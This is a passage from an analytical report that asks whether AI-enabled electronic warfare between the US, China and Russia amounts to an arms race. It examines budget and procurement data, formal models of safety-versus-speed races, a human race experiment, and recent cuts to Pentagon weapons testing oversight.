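Senior US Defense Department officials have used the term "arms race", which Scharre rejects. Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of procurement, warned in 2020 of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Michael Griffin, an under secretary of defense, said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it". He was calling for more investment, so this was a complaint that the United States had not started competing properly.

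Opponents of military AI also use the term "arms race." In 2015, prominent AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race would be almost inevitable if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons.

The Chinese Communist Party newspaper People's Daily published an article about AI in electronic warfare on 1 January 2026. According to a summary by Chinascope, it concluded that the technology was moving from experimental theory to active deployment and recommended defences such as frequency hopping, AI-generated decoys and backup communication links. The article is poor evidence that China has fielded such systems. It could still influence American planners, who have to decide how seriously to take it, and a security dilemma can worsen in this way even if neither side buys anything.

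### American spending on defence and drones

Scharre's 1% figure predates the Trump administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The administration requested $1.5 trillion, about 44% more than the year before and the largest increase since the Korean War, according to the National Law Review's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. Growth on that scale would easily exceed Wallace's threshold.

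But $350 billion of the total depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. Without that money, the increase would be about 9% before inflation, just under the threshold. By August, three of the four congressional committees responsible had marked up the request (McDougall, 2026, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*).

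The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion and cites China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as reasons. The committee also complains that one-off funding cannot replace steady increases. It puts the resulting defence budget at 3.22% of economic output, well below the Cold War average. This weakens the comparison with the nuclear arms race, when the military took a much larger share of the economy.

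The most striking increase is for autonomous systems. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for drones, received $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026, and the administration wants $53.6 billion for it in 2027. An official told Task & Purpose that the new figure combines spending on all unmanned systems work, including procurement, training and maintenance. Much of the apparent 237-fold growth may therefore be existing spending moved under one heading. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that most of the money would come through budget reconciliation.

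Some of the growth is probably real. Officials told reporters that the plan for drones and defences against them, worth more than $70 billion, would be the Pentagon's largest investment in these technologies so far (DefenseScoop, 2026). The drone group's share alone would be about 3.6% of the total request, more than three times Scharre's 1% estimate for AI. But that share would also pay for airframes, spare parts and remotely piloted drones, so it cannot simply replace his estimate.

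### American spending on electronic warfare

US spending on electronic warfare used to be falling. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 Electronic Warfare Funding Trends* added up programmes across the armed services and found that the Pentagon requested $9.231 billion for fiscal year 2022, 9% less than the $10.139 billion for 2019. The fall was larger after inflation. US spending in those years therefore did not show the growth expected in an arms race, even though the department had just published its strategy for the electromagnetic spectrum.

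The 2022 request came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it could not reflect what the Pentagon learned there. Some parts of the 2027 request are much larger. According to Munoz's *Pentagon budget 2027*, the Army wants $444 million for electronic warfare and signals intelligence, partly to equip two specialist battalions sooner. The Army's budget line for advanced electronic warfare technology would rise by 81% to $156 million, and Executive Gov reports that the Army justifies the increase by citing competition with China.

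The 81% increase is weak evidence of an arms race because it amounts to only about $70 million, less than the price of one F-35, and small budget lines often change a lot from year to year. *A Comprehensive Guide to the Navy's FY 2027 Budget Request* (Host, 2026) reports that the Navy also wants more money for the Next Generation Jammer. But the Navy's whole request is up 23%, so an increase for one jammer does not show that electronic warfare spending is growing faster than the rest of the budget.

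Not all of this money pays for AI. Executive Gov's *Army Requests Increased Funding for EW, SIGINT Technologies in Fiscal 2027* lists $124 million for the Manpack, the Army's portable jamming set, and the Army can buy more of these sets without buying any learning algorithms.

### Chinese AI contracts in 2020

China's official defence budget was $209 billion in 2021 and had grown by more than 6% a year over the previous decade, according to *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021). That growth rate is above Wallace's normal range but well short of 10%. The official figure omits several kinds of military spending, and the government does not publish how it divides its equipment money. Outsiders therefore cannot look up a total for electronic warfare in China's budget, as they can for the United States.

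Fedasiuk and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, looked at contracts instead. They collected 66,207 procurement records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published between the end of March and the beginning of December 2020. These included 18,354 public awards for equipment, ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. With some help from an AI assistant, the researchers searched the contract names for 14 terms such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and got 523 results. They then removed 180 that had nothing to do with AI, such as contracts for military education that matched the word "learning".

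The remaining 343 contracts made up 1.9% of the public awards. To estimate spending, CSET applied this percentage to the military's equipment budget of about $86 billion, which gives $1.6 billion a year. CSET presents this as a minimum because the most expensive projects are probably secret.

This calculation mistakenly treats a share of contracts as a share of spending. Only 205 of the AI contracts stated a value, and these averaged $240,000, for a total of about $49 million. If AI contracts were smaller than the military's other equipment contracts, 1.9% of the contracts would account for less than 1.9% of the spending. The secret projects push the true figure up, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether they outweigh the effect of the small contracts.

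Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that China and the United States were spending similar amounts on military AI. They cite estimates of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for American military AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Bloomberg Government's estimate for AI research alone that year was $5 billion. Because these estimates differ so much, a growth rate is meaningful only if the same people counted in the same way each year.

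### Were dozens of the contracts for cognitive electronic warfare?

Fedasiuk says in an opinion article about the results, *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept*, that "dozens" of the contracts were for AI systems used in cognitive electronic warfare. This is hard to reconcile with the full study, which puts only 29 of the 343 contracts under information operations and electronic warfare combined. That category also includes software for monitoring public opinion and work on cyber security.

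Fedasiuk may have counted contracts from other categories, since a drone that carries a jammer could be listed under vehicles. In the article, he mentions contracts for "microwave reconnaissance jamming drones" and for electromagnetic weapons that small drones could carry. Even so, he would need to list the contracts to support "dozens", and 29 is a safer upper limit for the study's own category.

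The contract descriptions also leave doubt about how much AI the work involved. The Chinese navy's submarine academy ordered work on adaptive beamforming, which cancels interference much as the antennas on Russia's drones do. Other units bought equipment for microwave jamming, for separating mixed signals, and for automatic gain control, which keeps a receiver's output steady as signals get stronger or weaker. Ordinary radios have had automatic gain control for about a century. A contract for it could involve machine learning, but the name alone is weak evidence that it does.

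The study is better evidence that Chinese researchers were reacting to the United States. Several Chinese research projects focused on jamming LOCUST and Gremlins, two American drone-swarm projects. An arms race requires this kind of specific response, although a research paper on jamming a swarm costs much less than a jammer.

### Who won the contracts of 2023 and 2024

A second CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined 2,857 AI-related award notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The notices were identified with keywords and a language model, and a sample was checked by hand. The 2,090 notices that stated a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which is close to the 2020 figure.

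The notices named 1,560 winners, 338 of which won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters of these repeat winners reported no state ownership, and most of those companies were founded after 2010. However, traditional suppliers won the most contracts per organisation. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which employs two of the researchers behind the simulated radar deployment programme, was among the leading winners.

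Private ownership is also hard to establish in China. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies said about themselves and expect that many of the apparently private ones have hidden or informal ties to the state. For electronic warfare, the result mainly suggests that companies with both civilian and military customers can supply some of the software. It does not show how many of these companies work on jamming.

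The second study is one of the few that allow growth to be measured with a consistent method. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, so it compares May to December of each year. The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 to 1,249, although the study gives the increase as 16%. Their stated value rose 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

An increase of 12.5% is above Wallace's threshold, but it covers only one year and one small part of Chinese procurement, and it excludes secret contracts. Wallace also meant the threshold to apply to a state's whole military budget, and spending on a new technology can easily grow that fast while total spending rises at the usual rate. The Chinese military was also trying to attract new suppliers at the time, so it may have published more notices without buying much more.

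### Electronic warfare among 9,000 requests

Contract awards usually list the winner and the price but include little detail about the product. Requests for proposals, in which the military describes what it wants to buy, contain more. In *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), also at CSET, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They reviewed a large part of them by hand and compared the machine translations with the Chinese originals.

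Their section on electronic warfare is short, but several of the requests correspond closely to the parts of a learning jammer:

- a monitoring system to find enemy transmissions and work out which ones belong together;
- software to detect and analyse very high frequency radio signals after training on incomplete or imprecise labels;
- research on identifying signals in order to jam them;
- a library of algorithms for interfering with communications;
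- tools to detect and disrupt satellite communications;
- algorithms to resist enemy jamming.

A library of jamming algorithms could replace the prepared responses in a traditional threat library. A program could select an algorithm, try it and switch to another if it failed. But the library could equally serve a human operator who picks from a menu, and it is unclear from the study which use the military intended.

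It is also impossible to tell how important these requests are. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by task, because many covered several tasks and others were too vague to classify. They report a concentration of requests about tracking ships and submarines, but do not report one for jamming. Many other requests mention the "cognitive domain", but these concern psychological warfare.

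Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments rather than for equipping the whole force. The researchers found no requests for major weapons and could not tell which projects produced anything that worked. Other researchers cannot easily check the findings, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually. Even so, some Chinese units were evidently still looking for suppliers of basic parts for an AI-enabled jammer in 2023 and 2024.

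### The request for sixteen H100 chips

McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a Chinese military research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025. The laboratory wanted these export-controlled chips to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with two Chinese language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba.

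"Electromagnetic characteristics" usually means the way an object reflects or gives off radio waves. A good model of this could help engineers recognise an aircraft on radar, hide their own aircraft, or design a convincing decoy. According to The Decoder, Chinese forces lack many of the recordings that military AI needs for training, including the signatures of various radars and weapons. Signals simulated with such a model might fill part of this gap, though relying on them would be risky, given that the French classifier lost most of its accuracy on real radio signals.

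The request is good evidence that the laboratory wanted the chips, but not that it received them or that the work concerned jamming. Sixteen H100s would fill two standard servers, about what a well-funded university group might use. McFaul and Bresnick describe the request as one of hundreds the Chinese military made for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, and say their data cannot show how much of this hardware the military uses.

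### Does electronic warfare fit the definition better?

Electronic warfare meets the condition about arms much better than military AI as a whole does. An AI budget may pay for translation, maintenance schedules or a warehouse, and Fedasiuk and colleagues found all of these in Chinese contracts. A military jammer has few uses besides fighting, even if its chips can also be used in a phone mast.

Mutual reaction is also easier to demonstrate in electronic warfare than in most other areas of military AI. In Ukraine, Russian engineers enlarged their antenna arrays in response to updates of the Lima jammer. But Russia and Ukraine are at war, and scholars generally use "arms race" for rivals that are preparing for a possible war. The evidence is thinner for the United States and China. Chinese researchers study how to jam named American projects, and the US Army cites China when it asks for money.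 The Army's justification is weaker evidence than the Chinese research, because officials who want a larger budget have an incentive to mention China.

The figures do not yet show an arms race by Wallace's definition, which requires spending to grow abnormally in at least two rival states at the same time. American funding requests for electronic warfare fell between 2019 and 2022, and the increases for 2027 cover only individual programmes. The Chinese contract data show growth in AI purchases of all kinds over a single year. Russia's imports of Western test instruments suggest continuing effort, but they cannot show how fast its spending on jammers is growing.

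Electronic warfare is therefore closer to an arms race than military AI in general is, but mainly in the biologists' sense of constant adaptation. The growth test may also suit software poorly. The Navy's machine-learning project for the Growler began with a contract worth about $7 million, less than a thousandth of what the Pentagon requested for electronic warfare in 2022. A government could double its work on machine-learning jammers several years in a row without noticeably changing its defence budget.

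## Formal models of races and safety

Economists and political scientists use formal models to work out when it would be rational to skip tests to get ahead of a rival. Spending figures cannot show whether competition makes armed forces less careful, because a government can double its budget for jammers and still test every one, or skip tests without spending more. Researchers specify what each side wants, knows and can choose, and then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side can do better by changing only its own choice. Most of these models concern advanced AI, and their assumptions only partly fit electronic warfare.

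### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and some maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. A less capable team can therefore compensate by taking fewer precautions.

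The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of a disaster that hits every team equally. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by going below s − Δ. Its chance of building a working AI, and so its payoff, would then be just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

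(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ / e (its lead divided by the enmity), or 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With enmity of 0.8, a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. The second team's expected payoff is then 0.05 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, raising its expected payoff from 0.1 to almost 0.3. A lead of 0.6 lets the leader choose 0.75, which cuts the chance of disaster to 25%. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

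The leader in this model does not want risk and cuts safety only because a rival is close behind. Lower enmity directly raises safety. If enmity were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the lead of 0.2 would give a safety level of 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

### What the teams know about each other

The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that do not know even their own. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams with enmity of 0.8, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

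| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 0.6 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 62.5% | 0% |
| Only its own | 77.8% | 27.0% |
| Both teams' | 75.0% | 34.7% |

The risk is lower in the right-hand column, where capabilities differ widely, because skimping on safety then rarely changes who wins. In both columns, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their position, since a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by skimping on safety.

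Whether it is safer for teams to know their rivals' capabilities depends on the model's parameters. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, so the winner takes very large risks only if both teams are weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks whenever the other team is close behind, however capable both are. If capabilities vary widely, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be very weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous.

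Adding teams always increases the danger when capabilities are all public or all unknown. For example, the 62.5% in the table rises to 75% with three teams instead of two.

### Races in which luck matters

The highest score always wins in this model, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore adapt the model to two states racing to use a dangerous new military technology. Their examples include biological weapons and powerful AI. They keep capability, safety and enmity, but a higher score only improves a state's chance of winning:

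chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap))

The gap is the state's own score minus its rival's, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a gap of 0.2, the stronger state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score always wins, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisiveness determines how much a state gains by giving up safety. Take two equally capable states that know they are equal. If one lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 × m / 4. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it, so it gains 0.01 × m × e × s / 4. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and in that case its technology is now more dangerous, which costs it 0.01 / 2. The gain and the cost balance at

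s = 2 / (m × e), with a maximum of 1

With enmity of 0.8, the states choose a safety level of 0.25 if m is 10 and 0.5 if m is 5. If m is below 2.5, they take every precaution, because skipping them would barely improve their chances. In the earlier model, two equal teams would take no precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the development of the atomic bomb to illustrate a change in decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US government had a much clearer idea of how to build a bomb. It spent heavily to build one quickly and went ahead with the first test in 1945, although some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

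In this model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are nearly equal cut safety sharply. In one set of simulations, with capabilities up to 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher. A state that did not know even its own capability was never more dangerous than one that did.

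The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues give illustrate these effects more than they test them. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961, the United States learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that fear of being behind can drive a rapid buildup, but the resulting danger was a larger arsenal, while the model is about accidents with rushed technology.

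In the model, the race becomes more dangerous if the loser also tests or uses its technology. Each state's precautions then do less to prevent a disaster, so each takes fewer. This version is closer to electronic warfare, because both sides field jammers whether or not theirs are the best.

### Later models

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. In the model, a state that is behind is dangerous only if it is very hostile and close enough to have a chance. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up. The model also includes risk compensation, in which states use a technology more boldly when it is safer. For example, an army might operate its jammers closer to an airport if they had a better filter for civilian frequencies.

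Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each shifts resources towards speed. Above a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit a company just as hard if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win, as Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In the same model, a company can slow the race by credibly promising caution, since its rivals should respond by slowing down too.

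Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about restraint by one company. In the main scenario, three racing AI companies get through a critical period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one company follows the limit, its rivals slow down only partly. The 18-month and 75% figures are assumptions from another organisation's scenario, so the comparison shows how the model works and is not a forecast.

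Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries at once, because none could get ahead. In electronic warfare, openness about algorithms would leave in place most of the military advantage, which depends more on secret recordings and powerful transmitters.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as such models predict. They paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race, using a game related to the one in *To regulate or not* (2019). In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on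 had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk for their group, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

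Two players who always chose Safe would average 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. In the two riskier groups, a player facing someone who always chose Safe would also do worse by always choosing Unsafe, averaging about 49 points at 60% instead of 59. But a player who always chose Safe against an opponent who always chose Unsafe would average only 5. The main reason to choose Unsafe in those groups was therefore the expectation that the other player would.

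After the first round, the 338 players in the main analysis chose Unsafe an average of 64% of the time in the lowest-risk group and 56% in both the middle and highest-risk groups. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

The strongest result, from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, is that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were,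 if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

Every player had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how much more careful people would be without one. Volunteers playing for a few pounds are also very different from officials who buy jammers. Still, players copied their opponents' risky moves, which suggests that a state could take a shortcut after seeing another state take one.

AI models are not a good substitute for human players in this game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play it, along with versions for up to five players. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs. Their choices could also change when the researchers presented the game differently.

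### A contest without a finish line

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the race ends when someone builds the first successful AI. Electronic warfare has no such endpoint, as the repeated updates to Ukraine's Lima jammer and Russia's antennas showed. Winning one round gives an advantage that may last weeks or months.

This weakens the prediction considerably, because enmity in these models includes both hostility and the harm from losing the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting on a next-generation fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because coming second would be only slightly worse than winning. A new jammer seems much closer to a new fighter than to the first atomic bomb. If losing a round counts as enmity of 0.2, two equal states choose full safety even at a decisiveness of 10.

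States can race even without a finish line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances steadily. Each company earns profits throughout, which rise when its own technology improves and fall when its rival's does. If either gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits forever.

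Suppose that racing together raises both companies' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research moves at half the racing speed. If the companies advanced only as fast as safety research, their profits would grow by 5% a year with no risk of disaster. Both are better off slowing to that pace once the annual risk from racing exceeds about 5%. But each may still be tempted to race ahead, because a company that advances alone also takes profit from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable at low risk, only restraint is stable at high risk, and either can be stable in between.

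Electronic warfare would fall at the low-risk end, since a faulty jammer is very unlikely to ruin both sides permanently. The model therefore predicts continuous racing that does the competitors little harm, but it does not account for harm to anyone else.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a similar endless contest between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. A defender may start with the advantage and lose it as both sides invest, partly because its own spending makes the attacker's spending more effective. This is a reason to expect the contest to continue, but this part of the model covers spending, not how carefully either side tests.

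War can impose a deadline even though the race to develop the technology has no finish line. If drones are attacking a city every night, a jammer that arrives three months late may be useless against the next version of the drone. Coming second is then a serious disadvantage again, which strengthens the incentive to skip checks.

### Unsafe systems that also fail in combat

In these models, every precaution makes a team slower or weaker. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats states the same way. It assumes that each state wants more capability than its rival and that safety slows capability down, which makes it almost inevitable that all of them end up with too little safety.

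Much of the work that counts as safety for a jammer also makes it a better weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of targeting software that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. The French signal classifier failed in a similar way on real radio signals. An army that skipped testing on real signals would have fielded the classifier sooner, but it would have worked poorly.

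A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how much this matters. If testing exposes faults and so recovers half the performance a team loses through precautions, the team's score becomes c − s/2. A rival then has to cut its safety level by twice as much to overtake, so the leader can choose a level of 2Δ / e. In the example with enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, safety rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If testing produced a net gain in performance, teams would have no reason to skip it.

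However, the buyer has to know this before the war. Officials can see a late delivery immediately, but a fault in recognising enemy signals may not appear until the enemy transmits them. A procurement office judged by delivery dates may therefore behave much as the original model predicts.

Some precautions also bring the user little or no military benefit. For example, a list of frequencies that a jammer must avoid gives the enemy channels it can use without being jammed. The models fit this kind of precaution much better than they fit tests of whether the jammer works.

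### Harm to the user and harm to others

Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. both assume that a disaster harms all competitors equally. But a defective jammer is more likely to harm its user, for example by blocking the user's own radios or failing to protect an aircraft. Bronk's warning about friendly fire in the spectrum concerns this kind of harm.

Users have more reason to be cautious about losses that fall on them alone than about losses they share with rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why, using the case of companies racing to build advanced AI. A company that waits may still suffer the shared catastrophe if its rival goes ahead, so the danger does not affect when it decides to move. Legal liability gives it a reason to wait if only the company responsible has to pay.

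The two-team example gives a similar result if a failure by the leader harms only the leader and the second team gains nothing from it. Because the leader's mistakes cannot hurt it, the second team is sure of a payoff of 1 − e if it stays behind, so it has no reason to overtake as long as 1 − e ≥ s − Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of 1 − e + Δ. With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, this raises the safety level from 0.25 to 0.4. With a lead of 0.6, it rises only from 0.75 to 0.8.

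Harm to outsiders, such as airline crews and merchant sailors who lose satellite navigation, has the opposite effect because it is not part of either side's payoff. A state that cared only about winning would take no precautions against it, even with no rival close behind. Competition can make this neglect worse but is not the original cause. Political embarrassment and the risk of drawing in a neutral country give governments some reason to care, but the models include neither.

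### Signals hidden until war

Armed forces hide their most important signals in peacetime, so the case in which every state knows every other state's capability does not apply. The closest case may be the one in which each state knows only its own capability, although states do see some of their rivals' equipment and record the signals rivals use in exercises.

But a state does not fully know how good its own equipment is either, because that depends partly on how it handles signals it has never received. F-35 pilots found this out in 2022 when they encountered an unfamiliar Russian radar mode. This resembles the safest case in both models, in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A state that does not know whether it is ahead cannot tell whether a shortcut would change the result.

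Governments probably do not respond to ignorance this calmly. In the models, each side knows the range of possible capabilities and calculates correctly. The American reaction to Soviet missiles that did not exist suggests that military planners who are unsure may assume the worst, and a state that believes it is behind has more reason to take risks.

Secrecy also makes mutual restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that a company is more tempted to break away when it can hide its progress for longer, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A radar's reserve mode can stay hidden for years. *The IAEA Solution* describes a possible way out, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. In electronic warfare, the leader could share safety methods, but showing a rival its secret signals would help the rival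 jam them.

Hidden signals also reduce the value of testing. A jammer can pass every test against known radars and still fail against a mode that the enemy has saved for war. Tests can still reveal interference with friendly radios, but their limits give an impatient official an argument for fielding the jammer and learning from combat. That argument will be most persuasive during a war against a closely matched enemy, when recordings of the real signals become available and any delay is damaging.

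## Testing and deployment rules under competition

Formal models predict that a close race gives states a reason to skip safety checks. Testing records are the best evidence of whether they do, but almost all the public ones are American. The US Congress requires an independent office to report every year on how major weapons perform in tests, and government auditors have examined that office's work. China and Russia publish very little about their testing. American shortcuts are therefore easier to find, but not necessarily more common.

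### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy memorandum in which US defence secretary Pete Hegseth justified taking more risks by describing military AI as a race. He wrote that the race would continue "for the foreseeable future" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

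He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behaviour matches what its designers and users want. In a memorandum to senior officials it could also mean agreement between offices, but the technical sense fits the subject better. A badly aligned jammer might disrupt the enemy's radar very well but also block its own side's radios.

Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, and his comparison cannot hold for every system. A clerk can correct a mistake in a routine letter drafted by a program, but a pilot may die before anyone notices that a jammer's software has misidentified a missile radar.

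He also ordered officials to "eliminate blockers" to a list of activities that includes test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing rules among the obstacles, though the order could also mean removing obstacles to testing. In a speech that month, he said that the department now treated barriers in these areas as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

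A new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not set by law. It cannot cancel the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons, but it can waive many of the rules on how and when to test, because those are department policy.

Hegseth also wants the department to be able to deploy the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for buying them. Unless a company provides a model early, testers would have at most a month to examine it, whereas the US Air Force typically spends 12 months testing a change to an F-16's main flight software. The target covers general-purpose models from AI companies, so it is more likely to affect the software that electronic warfare staff use on the ground than a jammer's signal classifier, which is a small program that engineers train on secret recordings. Analysts might, for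 example, use a new language model to draft threat library entries.

Open Arsenal, one of the memorandum's seven priority projects, is closer to electronic warfare. It aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The Air Force now takes about six months to write a single threat library entry. If software cut that to hours, testing would account for much more of the remaining delay, and officials would face more pressure to shorten the tests.

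The project leaders must report every month on how fast they deploy their systems. Hegseth also asked for measures of how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions, but the unclassified text sets no limit on how often a system may fail.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, reviews whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Before then, troops had received weapons such as the M16 rifle without adequate testing, and some failed in combat, according to POGO, an American group that monitors government. The armed services run most of the tests themselves. DOT&E approves the test plans for programmes on its oversight list, observes some of the testing and reports the results to Congress.

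In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) includes these figures for authorised civilian posts:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
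| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's report on the audit, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, of which 106 were filled. The table may leave out units that the office abolished. The initial cut was 66% if the office started with 89 posts and 76% if it started with 126.

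The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. There were about 3.0 programmes for each post in the table before the cuts and 3.8 in January 2026, so the workload per post seems to have grown even though the list was shorter. This ratio is a rough measure, because the posts include administrative staff and some programmes need far more work than others.

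Many of the 92 programmes left the list for reasons other than the staff cuts. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), GAO found that some had finished testing, some had merged and the Pentagon had cancelled others. DOT&E decided that it no longer needed to oversee some of the rest. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) adds that the office combined some entries to reflect how it was already working. Probably well under 92 weapons therefore lost independent oversight.

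The remaining staff told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare as one of the fields with gaps. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months, because the department had stopped work on the contract of the organisation that stores it. They warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify a case of this, though such faults are hard for an auditor to find.

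### Electronic warfare programmes on and off the list

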